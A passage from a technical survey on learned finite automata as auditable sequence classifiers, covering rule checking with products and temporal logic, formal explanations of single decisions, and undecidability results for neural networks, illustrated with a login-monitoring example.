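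Lutz and colleagues also add penalties purely to make the diagram easier to read. They reward arrows from a state back to itself (which can be left out of the drawing), parallel arrows between the same two states, and arrows into a sink state that stands for "normal". Different penalties led to automata with different languages from the same data, so choosing a tidier diagram can change how sequences are classified.

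### Several small automata instead of one

An automaton that enforces several requirements at once must track all of them in each state, and it can become large and intricate. One remedy is to learn several small automata and accept a trace only if all of them accept it. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) use a sample with the positive traces aab, aaa and ab and the negative traces b and aba. No single two-state automaton fits this sample, but a pair does. For example, one can accept every trace that contains an a, which excludes b. The other can start in a rejecting state, change state at every a, and go to its accepting state at every b, which excludes aba.

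The only real change to the SAT encoding is that every automaton must accept each positive trace, while at least one must reject each negative trace. The formula becomes very large because it needs a copy of the variables for each automaton and each node of the prefix tree. Meng and colleagues therefore compress the tree before they build the formula, by merging nodes from which exactly the same labelled traces continue. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe had done this for single automata. With several automata, each negative trace must keep its own node. If two shared a node, the solver could return a solution in which some automaton rejects one of them but none rejects the other.

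For traces of length ten over five symbols, the compression reduced a tree of 3.4 million nodes to about 444,000. On 1,090 problems with four symbols, where the task was to find six automata, the older method solved 72 and mostly ran out of memory, while the new one solved 1,089. Such a decomposition helps an auditor because each automaton works like a separate requirement, and the auditor can see which one a rejected trace violates. Meng and colleagues did not test whether people understand the small automata better than a single large one, and nothing in the method ensures that each automaton corresponds to a requirement a person would recognise.

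### Large and numeric alphabets

All the methods so far need an alphabet small enough to list. A heart rate or an amount of money can take thousands of values, and an automaton with a separate arrow for each would be unreadable and would have learned nothing about values missing from the training data. A symbolic automaton has conditions on its arrows instead of single symbols, such as "at least 0 and below 100".

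The usual strategy of merging states in a detailed tree does not suit this case, because the tree would have one arrow for each observed value and none for the values in between. Habermehl and Loulergue's algorithm, SAI, instead starts with a chain in which every arrow admits every value, so that traces differ only in length. This chain normally has contradictory states, which should both accept and reject. In each round, SAI first tries to merge a blue state with a red one, as RPNI does. If that is impossible, it tries to turn a blue state red, and if the state is contradictory, it splits the arrow leading to that state into two arrows with narrower conditions. Habermehl and Loulergue prove that SAI also has characteristic samples, whose size grows with the square of the automaton's size.

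A sample that is not characteristic may not determine where the boundary between values lies. Suppose 0 is a positive example and 100 is a negative one. The boundary could be at 1, 50 or 100, and each choice fits the data equally well. This problem seldom arises with a small alphabet, because every symbol usually occurs somewhere in the sample. The diagram of a symbolic automaton shows one exact number on the arrow, so a reader has to look up the closest training values on either side to judge how closely the data determine that number.

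## Checking a learned automaton against a rule

A learned automaton is a finite table, whichever algorithm produced it, so a program can answer questions about every possible trace by searching that table. The second premise of the argument, that an auditor's questions can be answered exactly and with little computation, depends on this. The premise easily holds for one deterministic automaton and a short rule, but answers can require a great deal of computation when the rule is complicated or the classifier consists of many automata.

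### Questions that a graph search can answer

An automaton accepts at least one trace exactly when a path of arrows leads from the start state to an accepting state. A breadth-first search visits states in order of distance from the start and follows each arrow at most once, so it quickly finds a shortest accepted trace or shows that none exists. For the login automaton, that trace is ffx. This emptiness test is worth running first because an automaton that never flags a session satisfies every rule that begins "no flagged session".

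Two constructions reduce most other questions to the same search. The complement of a DFA accepts exactly the traces that the DFA rejects. One builds it by first adding a dead-end state if any arrows are missing, then swapping the accepting and non-accepting states. In the product of two DFAs, each state is a pair of states, one from each DFA. The product starts in the pair of start states, and each symbol updates both states in the pair. If the DFAs have n and m states, the product has at most n·m, and one can choose which pairs accept to suit the question.

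Automaton A is included in automaton B if B accepts every trace that A accepts. To test this, the program searches the product of the two automata for a reachable pair of states in which A accepts and B rejects. If it finds one, the symbols along the path to that pair form a witness, which is a trace that A accepts and B rejects. Otherwise, inclusion holds for traces of every length. When A is the classifier and B accepts exactly the traces that obey a rule, the test shows whether every trace the classifier accepts obeys the rule.

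| Operation | What an auditor learns | Time, for n and m states and k symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | Whether the classifier ever answers yes, and a shortest trace that makes it do so | k·n |
| Complement | Which traces the classifier clears | n |
| Product | How two automata behave on the same trace | k·n·m |
| Inclusion | Whether every flagged trace obeys a rule | k·n·m |
| Equivalence | Whether two classifiers agree on every trace | almost k·(n + m) |
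| Minimisation | The smallest automaton that makes the same decisions | k·n·log n |

*Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) describes an algorithm by Hopcroft and Karp that tests equivalence with less computation than two inclusion tests. The algorithm assumes that the two start states are equivalent and puts them in one group. Equivalent states must lead to equivalent states under every symbol, so it also joins the groups of their successors, and continues in this way. If an accepting state and a rejecting state end up in the same group, the automata are not equivalent. The automata have n + m states in total and each join leaves one group fewer, so there are fewer than n + m joins. After a classifier is retrained, an auditor can use this test to find out whether any decisions changed or only the numbering of the states.

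Minimisation works in the opposite direction, starting with two groups, the accepting states and all the others, and splitting a group whenever some symbol leads its members into different groups. The login automaton is already as small as possible, so each of its states ends up in its own group. The k·n·log n in the table is the running time of Hopcroft's algorithm, as given in *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010).

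Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025) tested these operations on graphics cards in *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*. One automaton, derived from a model of a concurrent system, shrank from 1,112,491 states to 266 in about 0.14 seconds. Another kept all of its 40,007 states, so minimisation doesn't always make an automaton readable. Their largest equivalence check covered about a billion states and took roughly four minutes. It compared an artificial automaton with itself, which keeps the number of reachable pairs as low as possible. However, learned classifiers are far smaller, and even RPNI's unreadable automaton for the coding agent's records would be a small input.

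### Two rules for the login automaton

Suppose an auditor wants to verify the rule "no session is flagged without an export". An automaton for this rule needs two states, n for "no export yet" and e for "an export has occurred". Its product with the login automaton has eight pairs of states. Starting from (q0, n), failed and successful logins lead only to (q0, n), (q1, n) and (q2, n). An export changes n to e permanently, and from there the search reaches (q0, e), (q1, e), (q2, e) and (q3, e). The only pair that would break the rule is (q3, n), a flagged session with no export. The rule holds for every trace because the search can't reach that pair.

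The second rule is "no flagged session has a successful login immediately before an export". Its automaton has three states. In r1, the last event was a successful login. In r2, an export has directly followed a successful login at some point, and the automaton stays there. In r0, neither is the case. The search now looks for (q3, r2):

| Events read | Pairs reached for the first time |
|---|---|
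| 0 | (q0, r0) |
| 1 | (q1, r0), (q0, r1) |
| 2 | (q2, r0), (q0, r2) |
| 3 | (q2, r1), (q3, r0), (q1, r2) |
| 4 | (q3, r2), (q3, r1), (q2, r2) |

The check reaches the forbidden pair after four events: f, f, s, x. The automaton therefore violates the rule, and ffsx is the shortest sequence that shows this.

Both rules restrict which sessions the classifier may flag. An auditor should also check that it flags the sessions it must, such as every session containing ffx. This is an inclusion test with the automaton and the rule swapped, and the login automaton passes it. Shvo and colleagues give properties of both kinds for automata that DISC learned. One automaton detects that a player of an educational game is trying to talk to a character called Ford, and accepts only if the player talks to Ford or moves to a certain sitting area. Another recognises one type of computer player in a strategy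 game, and accepts every trace that begins with one particular action, whatever comes later. Anyone who knows the game can judge whether that first action is enough to identify this type of player.

### From a temporal-logic rule to an automaton

Auditors can write each rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) and let a program translate it into an automaton, which few would want to draw themselves. The version for finite traces, LTLf, adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Next φ" means that there is another event and φ holds at it. "Eventually φ" means that φ holds now or later, and "always φ" means that it holds from now to the end. "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every point before it. The first rule becomes "eventually x", which every flagged session must satisfy.

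The second rule becomes "always: if s, then the next event, if there is one, is not x". A program can translate it into an automaton by formula progression, which *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) uses. Each state of the automaton is a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. After f or x, the original formula still has to hold, so the state doesn't change. After s, the formula becomes "the next event, if there is one, is not x, and the original formula holds from there on". If x comes next, the formula becomes "false", which nothing can satisfy. These three formulas correspond to r0, r1 and r2.

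Without the words "if there is one", the rule would require another event after every successful login, and the checker would report ffxs as a violation just because the session ended with a login. Formulas written for infinite traces can also change meaning on finite ones. Shvo and colleagues give "always eventually coffee" as a property of their detector for people fetching coffee. But *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) shows that on a finite trace this formula requires only that the last event be coffee. The detector also accepts traces that continue after the coffee, so the correct property on finite traces is "eventually coffee".

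Some rules can't be written in LTLf, which can express only what counter-free automata can recognise. For example, an auditor can't use it to require an even number of a's, although a two-state automaton can check this. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore propose an extension, LDLf, that can express every regular language and is no harder to check in the worst case.

The translation can produce a very large DFA. It usually goes through a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which may have several arrows for the same state and symbol and accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. For the rule "the tenth event from the end is an export", an NFA needs only 11 states. At each export, one path stays in the start state and another moves on to count the nine events that should follow. A DFA has only one path for each trace, so its state has to record which of the last ten events were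 exports, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the rule is about the twentieth event from the end, the DFA needs more than a million.

In the worst case, the NFA is exponentially larger than the formula, and the DFA is exponentially larger than the NFA (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*). Umili and Capobianco observe that the DFA is often quite small in practice. De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that an auditor can avoid one of these two exponential increases by writing rules about the past, such as "no export so far has directly followed a login". Translating an existing rule into that form takes a lot of computation, so the auditor has to write it that way from the start.

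A program can check a classifier without building a DFA for the rule. It negates the formula, builds an NFA that accepts violations, and searches the product of that NFA and the classifier. It can compute each NFA state when the search reaches it, rather than building the whole NFA first. The search time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but it grows only in proportion to the size of the classifier. Since most rules that people write are a line or two long, the size of a learned automaton rarely makes the check impractical.

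This applies to traces that end. For systems that run forever, Bansal and colleagues count a run as satisfying an LTLf rule if some finite beginning of the run satisfies it, and they prove that checking such systems is exponentially harder in the worst case than checking systems that end. If a monitor reads an endless log, its auditor would do better to define where a session stops.

### Correcting a model with a product

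If a classifier breaks a rule, taking the product of the two gives a corrected classifier that can't break it. For the login automaton and the second rule, the search reaches 11 of the 12 pairs of states, and minimisation reduces these to eight states, twice as many as the original automaton has.

The eight-state automaton no longer accepts ffsx, but it also rejects ffxsx, a session in which somebody exports data after two failed logins, then logs in successfully and exports again. The old automaton raised the alarm at the third event and kept it on. The corrected one raises it at the third event but withdraws it at the fifth, so an intruder could clear the alarm by logging in and exporting once more. The rule forbids a successful login before any export in a flagged session, but the company only wanted a successful login to cancel earlier failures. The rule for that is "every flagged session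 contains two failures directly followed by an export". Minimising the product with this second rule gives the same four-state automaton as redirecting the arrow for s in q2.

Even with the better rule, the resulting automaton needs to be rerun on the labelled traces, because a product of this kind can only change a yes to a no. It removes the false alarm when an employee mistypes a password and leaves the trace ffsx, but it also misses an intruder who leaves the same trace. If the data contain even one such break-in, correctly labelled, the rerun will show that the automaton misses it.

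The auditor can also compute which traces the old automaton accepts and the new one rejects. A search finds ffsx first, and an automaton can be built that accepts exactly these traces. They include sessions that never occurred in the data, but deciding which of the lost alarms were justified requires the data or a person. If the classifier misses positives, the auditor needs the union instead, which uses the same pairs of states but accepts when either state in the pair accepts.

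Correcting an automaton in DISC changes the acceptance rates that go into the final label, so one has to estimate them again. Shvo and colleagues note that one can instead add constraints to the optimisation problem before learning. The solver then searches for the best automaton that satisfies them, whereas a product only removes traces from an automaton that the solver chose without the rule.

### Where the answers stop being cheap

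The running times in the table are for deterministic automata. In an NFA, one path for a trace may end in an accepting state and another in a rejecting state, so swapping the two kinds of state doesn't give the complement. The standard remedy is to convert the NFA into a DFA first, which can take exponential time and space. Inclusion between NFAs, or between regular expressions, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known algorithm always solves it in polynomial time. Even deciding whether an NFA accepts every trace is PSPACE-complete, and *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (2021) shows that this remains true for very simple languages over two symbols.

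Cuartas Granada and colleagues had this problem with real security rules. They combined 98 regular expressions for malicious file-transfer traffic into an NFA with 30,590 states and about 2.75 million arrows, and their software could not convert it to a DFA. They could still run the inclusion tests they needed to explain single decisions, using a library built for such work, so some instances are practical despite PSPACE-completeness. But with an NFA, an auditor can't count on getting an answer. Learning a DFA as the classifier avoids this problem, though it can return if the rule is a long regular expression for the permitted traces and the program has to complement it.

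A classifier made of several DFAs poses a different problem. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether all the DFAs in a list accept some common trace is PSPACE-complete. The proof treats a trace as the log of a computation. Each automaton checks one small part of the log, such as a single memory cell, and rejects the trace if that part contains an error. A trace that all of them accept is therefore a correct record of a whole computation, even though each automaton is tiny and easy to read.

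The obvious method is to search the product, which can have nᵏ states for k automata with n states each. In *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, Wehar (2025) proves that no algorithm solves the general problem in time N²⁻ᵋ for any ε > 0, where N is the size of the whole input. If an older conjecture about memory and time is true, no method for a fixed k is much faster than nᵏ.

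DISC learns one automaton per class. On the household sensor data, it learns 14 automata with an average of 3.0 states, so their product has up to about 4.8 million states. On the strategy-game data, the product of 11 automata with an average of 8.8 states could have about 25 billion, more than 20 times as many as in the largest check by Heemstra and colleagues. The search may reach only a small part of these states, but one can't know that beforehand.

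If the product is small enough, an auditor can mark each of its states with DISC's final label, which depends only on which automata accept. This gives a single automaton for the whole classifier, so a rule verified on it holds for the label the user receives, not just for the separate automata. If the product is too large, an auditor can still answer narrower questions. For example, checking whether the automata for two classes ever accept the same trace means examining at most 100 pairs of states when each automaton has ten. When a classifier accepts only if all its parts accept, as in the decompositions of Meng and colleagues, a rule about accepted traces holds for the whole classifier if it holds for any one part. The rule can also hold for the whole classifier without holding for any single part, because several parts may enforce it together.

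An automaton can only be checked against rules that someone has written, and passing some rules is little evidence that it would pass others. The login automaton never flags a session without an export, and it flags every session that contains ffx. An auditor who had written only these two rules would have approved it without seeing ffsx.

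## Explaining a single decision of an automaton

People usually complain about one decision rather than the rule that covers every trace. If the login automaton flags an employee's session, the employee will want to know which events set off the alarm, and perhaps what would have let the session pass. Both answers can be computed exactly from the automaton, but reading them off its diagram is less reliable than it looks.

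### Why the path does not explain the decision

The path through the states can leave a decision unexplained and even point to the wrong events. In an example from Cuartas Granada and colleagues, an automaton reads the trace bbbbb. It moves from state 0 to state 2, then to the accepting state 5, where it stays for the other three events. Anyone following this path would give the first two b's as the reason for acceptance. But the automaton accepts every trace of length five with a b in the third position, so the third b is enough by itself, even though on this path it only leads from state 5 back to state 5.

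The login automaton has the same problem with the trace ffxx, which takes it through q0, q1, q2, q3 and q3. The first export appears to cause the alarm and the second to make no difference. But if the third event had been something else, the second export would have set off the alarm instead. An explanation therefore has to consider traces that didn't occur as well as the path the automaton took.

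### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Cuartas Granada and colleagues define explanations as sets of positions in the trace. In the simplest version, they compare the trace only with other traces of the same length.

An abductive explanation of why an automaton made a decision is a set of positions whose symbols guarantee that decision, whatever symbols are in the other positions. The set must also be minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any position is dropped from the set.

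A contrastive explanation is a set of positions in the trace where changing the symbols could reverse the decision while the rest of the trace stays the same. The set must be minimal, meaning that changes at only some of its positions could not reverse the decision.

The table below tests several sets of positions for ffxx. A question mark stands for any of the three symbols.

| Positions kept | Traces that agree with ffxx there | What the automaton does |
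|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | ffx? | Accepts all of them |
| 1, 2, 4 | ff?x | Accepts all of them |
| 1, 2 | ff?? | Rejects some, such as ffss |
| 1, 3, 4 | f?xx | Rejects some, such as fsxx |
| 2, 3, 4 | ?fxx | Rejects some, such as sfxx |

The abductive explanations are therefore {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, which means the session was flagged because of the two failed logins and either one of the exports. The rejected traces in the table give the contrastive explanations, which are {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. Changing one failed login would have been enough to avoid the alarm, but changing only one export would not.

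Each abductive explanation shares at least one position with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, we could reverse the decision without changing any of the positions that are supposed to guarantee it. Conversely, any set that includes a position from every contrastive explanation, called a hitting set, guarantees the decision. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so a complete list of one kind determines the other.

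An explanation can be short even if the automaton is too large to read. The rule "the tenth event from the end is an export" needs a DFA with 1,024 states. But for any trace of ten or more events, the tenth position from the end is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove this for every such rule. An auditor could therefore check individual decisions without reading the whole automaton.

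The restriction to traces of the same length can change the explanation. The login automaton rejects fsfx, and the only abductive explanation is {2}, because a successful login in the second position leaves no room for two failures and an export in a trace of four events. This is correct, but a security officer would not give it as the reason. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also define versions in which any number of symbols can replace a freed event. The only abductive explanation for fsfx is then the entire trace, since any freed position could contain a complete break-in. The explanations for ffxx stay the same. Anyone who presents such an explanation to a user should state which replacements it allows.

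*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports the common criticism that such explanations, for machine-learning models in general, can become very large or uninformative because they must hold over all possible inputs. For a session classifier, those inputs include sequences that the server could never produce. An auditor who has an automaton for the possible sequences could exclude the rest by taking its product with the classifier.

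### Finding one explanation and finding all of them

To find an abductive explanation, the algorithm starts with every position kept and tries to free them one at a time. A position stays free if the decision is still guaranteed, and otherwise the algorithm keeps it. For ffxx, working from left to right, the algorithm has to keep positions 1 and 2, can free position 3, and then has to keep position 4, which gives {1, 2, 4}. Working from right to left gives {1, 2, 3}, so the explanation the employee receives can depend on the arbitrary order in which the algorithm tries the positions.

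Each step requires an inclusion test, as checking a rule does. For a DFA, the test can be done by tracking all the states the automaton might be in. For ff?x, these are {q0}, {q1}, {q2}, {q2, q3} and finally {q3}, and q3 is an accepting state. For ff??, the last set is {q2, q3}. Since q2 is a rejecting state, positions 1 and 2 are not enough to guarantee acceptance.

A trace of n events requires n tests. Each test reads n positions and, at each position, follows at most one arrow per state and symbol. With m states and k symbols, the total time is therefore at most proportional to k·m·n². For ten states, twenty symbols and a hundred events, that is about two million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. The search for a contrastive explanation, which starts with every position free and fixes as many as possible, has the same bound.

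The bound depends on the classifier being a DFA. Suppose that it is a regular expression, and that any number of symbols, including none, can replace a freed event. If no events are kept, every trace is possible, so the empty set is an abductive explanation exactly when the expression accepts every trace. An algorithm that finds one explanation would therefore decide whether a regular expression accepts every trace, which is PSPACE-complete. Cuartas Granada and colleagues conclude that finding even one such explanation is PSPACE-hard.

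Finding all the explanations can be impractical even for a DFA because there are too many. Suppose an automaton rejects a trace of 26 events, and the only way to get the trace accepted is to change both events in one of its 13 adjacent pairs. There are 13 contrastive explanations, but an abductive explanation has to include one event from each pair, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 of those.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the hitting-set relation to list abductive and contrastive explanations together. For ffxx, testing each position by itself finds the contrastive explanations {1} and {2}. The smallest set that hits both is {1, 2}, but it doesn't guarantee acceptance, so the algorithm searches the other positions for a contrastive explanation and finds {3, 4}. The minimal sets that hit all three are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Both guarantee acceptance, and no other candidates remain, so the list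 is complete. For longer traces, a SAT solver generates the candidates. A different solver can generate the smallest candidates first, so that the first abductive explanation it finds has as few positions as possible.

### Experiments with complete lists

They tested this on four kinds of automata, with a limit of ten minutes for each trace:

- For packet inspection, they used their large NFA for malicious file-transfer traffic. The inputs had 4 to 2,557 symbols, with an average of 156.
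- They generated 64 automata that look for one or more random patterns, and tested them on traces of 100 to 1,000 symbols.
- They took 810 real DNA sequences, averaging 1,246 nucleotides, each with a known motif (a short recurring pattern).
- They generated 861 mazes, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells. Each automaton accepts the paths that reach the exit without hitting a wall, and the task was to explain why it rejected a path with one to five random errors.

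Apart from the packet-inspection NFA, the automata had between 10 and 2,500 states. The algorithm took about 20 seconds on average, excluding the cases that reached the time limit, which included around 1,000 of the maze problems. The random patterns were difficult when the automaton rejected a long trace, because there are very many ways to insert a missing pattern. In the unfinished cases of this type, the algorithm had found about 52,000 abductive explanations on average before time ran out.

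Overall, a decision had on average 50 abductive explanations of 11 positions each and 255 contrastive explanations of 15 positions each. One explanation of 11 positions may be manageable, but few people would read fifty of them. Cuartas Granada and colleagues state that they wanted to measure performance, not how meaningful the explanations are to people, so the experiments are evidence only about computing time.

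### Scoring the positions

Formal feature attribution summarises a long list of abductive explanations by scoring each position by the share of explanations that contain it. For ffxx, positions 1 and 2 appear in both explanations and score 1, while positions 3 and 4 each appear in one and score 0.5.

These scores can be misleading because they ignore the size of the explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give the example of a rejected path of 13 moves through a maze. The last move is an abductive explanation by itself, since no path of 13 moves that ends with a step to the right can succeed in this maze. The other seven explanations contain two moves each. Move 11 appears in five of them and gets the highest score, 0.625. The last move is the only one that guarantees rejection by itself, but it gets the lowest score of any move in the explanations, 0.125, because it appears in only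 one of them.

SHAP scores are a widely used alternative that comes from game theory. Let v(S) be the probability that the automaton accepts if the positions in S keep their symbols and the others are drawn at random. The score of position i is the average increase in this probability when i is added to the kept positions:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of positions that do not contain i. If all three symbols are equally likely at each position, the scores for ffxx are about 0.36, 0.42, 0.04 and 0.10. They add up to the difference between 1 and 7/81, the share of all traces of length four that the automaton accepts. The second failed login scores higher than the first because all seven accepted traces have an f in the second position, but only five begin with f. Similarly, five of the seven end with an export, but only three have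 one in the third position. Counting explanations treats both pairs of events as equal.

SHAP scores therefore depend on the assumed probabilities of events. They are also hard to compute directly, because the number of sets S doubles with each additional event. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) avoid summing over every set for weighted automata, which have numbers on their arrows and include DFAs as a special case. They represent each set S as a pattern of symbols and gaps, and replace the sum with a few operations on automata. This takes polynomial time if the probability of each event depends only on the event before it. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that nobody had given a formal argument for the common assumption that automata are more transparent than neural networks. Their theorem provides part of one,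 although a score that is easy to compute may still be hard to interpret.

An auditor would probably prefer to take the probabilities from the recorded sessions. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) that whether this is practical depends on the type of SHAP score. The original type draws the missing events from sessions that agree with the kept events, and for weighted automata it is NP-hard to compute from a dataset. A second type ignores the kept events when drawing the missing ones. It takes polynomial time to compute, but it can combine the start of one session with the end of another, producing sessions that would never occur.

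### Counterfactuals by edit distance

DISC explains a rejected trace by finding the trace the automaton accepts that is closest in edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one trace into the other. Shvo and colleagues compute this distance with Robert Wagner's 1974 algorithm, whose running time grows with the square of the number of states. A template then turns the edits into an English sentence.

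One learned automaton detects DroidKungFu4, a family of Android malware, from the system calls that a program makes. It rejects the trace sendto, epoll_wait, recvfrom, gettid, getpid, read. The explanation is that it would have accepted the trace without the final "read". This may be more useful to an auditor than to a user, because it shows that the automaton classified the first five calls as malware and that a single call to read data reversed the decision. The auditor then has a reason to check whether this family never makes that call at this point, or whether its makers could escape detection by adding one.

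Such an explanation applies to only one of DISC's automata, so the suggested edit might not change the final label. If the product of all the automata is small enough to build, an auditor can use it to explain the final label instead.

If only substitutions are allowed, the edit distance is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. Insertions and deletions make the method more flexible, and suggesting that somebody remove an event is often more natural than suggesting a replacement. What the method lacks is an answer to "why this decision?", and Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that the edits can be a poor substitute for one. Suppose an automaton accepts any session with 100 failed logins in a row, and it rejects a session of 200 successful ones. The closest accepted session is 100 edits away. But two events explain the rejection, the 100th and the 200th. As long as both are successful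 logins, there is no room for 100 consecutive failures in a session of this length. (The positions given in their proof, the first and the 100th in this example, would leave exactly enough room at the end, but this slip doesn't affect the result.)

The counterfactual in this example is correct, since the session would need 100 changes to be accepted. That distance is useful to someone who wants a different outcome, but it doesn't explain why the automaton rejected the session.

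### Explaining why a trace breaks a rule

An auditor who checks a classifier against a rule may get a witness, and a long witness needs an explanation too. For example, ffsx breaks the rule that no successful login comes immediately before an export. The abductive explanation is {3, 4}, and changing either event would satisfy the rule. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines both kinds of explanation directly for LTLf rules, without converting the rule to an automaton first. In its traces, several things can be true at each step, and an explanation can include events that did not happen.

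One example is a delivery robot that must eventually serve every request and must charge in the step after its battery runs low. In a trace of two steps, it receives a request at each step, delivers nothing, and has a low battery at the second step. The low battery alone is an abductive explanation for the violation, because there is no third step in which the robot could charge. Removing the low battery and adding a delivery at the second step would be enough to satisfy both requirements.

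Fionda and colleagues prove that the hitting-set relation holds here too, and that their contrastive explanations are the same as the minimal causes in an earlier theory of why traces violate rules, which was based on Joseph Halpern's definition of causation. Computing these explanations is harder than for a DFA. Even for a one-step trace, an LTLf rule can be any formula of propositional logic, so checking whether a set of observations guarantees a violation is coNP-complete. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time, whereas the same check for a DFA takes a single pass over the trace.

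They tested their program on 3,422 problems from six real event logs, including one about the treatment of patients with sepsis, using rules that a separate program had learned from the logs. Given ten seconds of computing time per problem, their program listed all explanations for about 30% of the problems. It found the first abductive explanation after 0.09 seconds on average and the first contrastive one after about a second, although in 155 cases it found no contrastive explanation in time. Among the completed problems, the typical abductive explanation, which gives the reason for a verdict, had four to six observations, depending on the log. The typical contrastive explanation, which gives the changes needed to reverse the verdict, had 12 to 20.

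## Why the same questions are harder to answer for neural networks

An auditor can ask the same questions about a neural network. Does it ever flag a session without an export? Does the retrained version make the same decisions as the old one? Which events determined the decision in this employee's case? The last premise of the argument, that neural sequence models lack the advantages of automata, is partly a claim about these questions. Networks on real computers have limited precision, so an algorithm can always find the answer in principle, though it may need far more time than anyone has. For idealised networks that calculate with unlimited precision, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can always answer them.

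### How far one has to search

Searches in a DFA are short because the shortest trace it accepts never visits the same state twice. If it did, cutting out the loop would give a shorter accepted trace. In a DFA with n states, this trace has at most n − 1 events, so an auditor who finds no accepted trace up to that length knows that none exists. The same bound holds for the shortest witness against a rule, where n is the number of states in the product.

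Testing a single trace on a neural network is also quick, so one run is enough to check whether a proposed witness is genuine. But proving that no witness exists requires knowing when to stop looking, which depends on how long the shortest witness could be. For some kinds of network, no program can calculate a limit on that length.

### Recurrent networks with unlimited precision

A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape for storing symbols. In 1995, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. They needed 886 units to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. An earlier version of the proof, in Siegelmann's *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), used about 1,000.

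The number of units is fixed but the tape can grow without limit, so the network has to store the tape in the digits of its numbers. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) outline how this works in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Two stacks hold the symbols on either side of the machine's current position, and each stack is a single number in base 4. For example, if the digit 3 stands for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0, a stack with 1, 0, 1 from the top down is 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. Dividing by 4 makes room for a new symbol on top. Multiplying by 4 moves the top symbol in front of the point, where the network can read and remove it. Each stored symbol takes two more binary digits, so the method only works if there is no limit on how many digits a number can have.

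It follows that emptiness is undecidable for these networks, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine for every network whether it accepts any trace. For any Turing machine, we can build a recurrent classifier with a single symbol, a, that carries out one step of the machine per event and accepts if the machine halts at exactly that step. If the machine halts after 5,000 steps, the classifier accepts the trace of 5,000 a's, and if the machine never halts, the classifier accepts nothing. We could therefore use an emptiness test to determine whether the machine ever halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every machine.

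*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies language models with one layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. These networks predict a probability for each possible next symbol, and multiplying the probabilities of the symbols in a trace gives the probability of the whole trace. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether two such networks give every trace the same probability, or whether a network with fewer units could give the same probabilities. For DFAs, fast algorithms can decide whether two automata accept the same traces, and whether a smaller automaton could accept the same traces as a given one.

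It is also undecidable whether a network is consistent, meaning that its probabilities for all finite traces add up to 1. An inconsistent network assigns some probability to traces that never end. If we know that a network is consistent, we can find its most probable trace by going through traces one by one until the remaining probability is smaller than that of the best trace found so far. But no program can calculate an upper limit on the length of that trace from the size of the network.

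An auditor is more likely to want to compare a network with an automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is undecidable whether a recurrent language model and a probabilistic automaton define the same probabilities. It is also undecidable whether the network gives at least a certain weight to at least one trace that a given DFA accepts. This second question is a rule check in which the DFA accepts the traces that break the rule.

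In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks that answer yes or no, because these networks can simulate probabilistic automata. No algorithm can decide in general whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some trace with a probability of at least one half. DeepDFA starts with a probabilistic automaton and makes it deterministic. Determinism, rather than the small number of states, therefore makes the result easy to check.

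### Transformers with unlimited precision

Transformers need different proofs because they don't pass a single state along. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, in which each position can attend to all the others. They proved that emptiness is undecidable if attention selects only the positions with the highest score and the input includes detailed information about each symbol's position. This remains true even if the bits of precision grow only with the logarithm of the trace's length. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) distinguish four assumptions about precision, in which the number of bits is fixed, grows logarithmically with the length, grows polynomially with it, or is unlimited. Only a fixed number describes a particular piece of hardware.

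Transformers used in practice have softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that emptiness (whether a model accepts no sequence at all) is undecidable for these too, even with only two attention layers and no information about the order of events.

Their proof uses attention to multiply two counts. For example, the trace fffss has three failed logins (f) and two successful ones (s), and the transformer adds an end marker, which makes six positions. The first round of attention averages equally over all six positions a value that is 1 at each f and 0 elsewhere, so every position receives 1/2. This number is then set to 0 at every position except the two s positions, so the next average is 1/6. This equals 3 · 2/6², the product of the two counts divided by the square of the number of positions.

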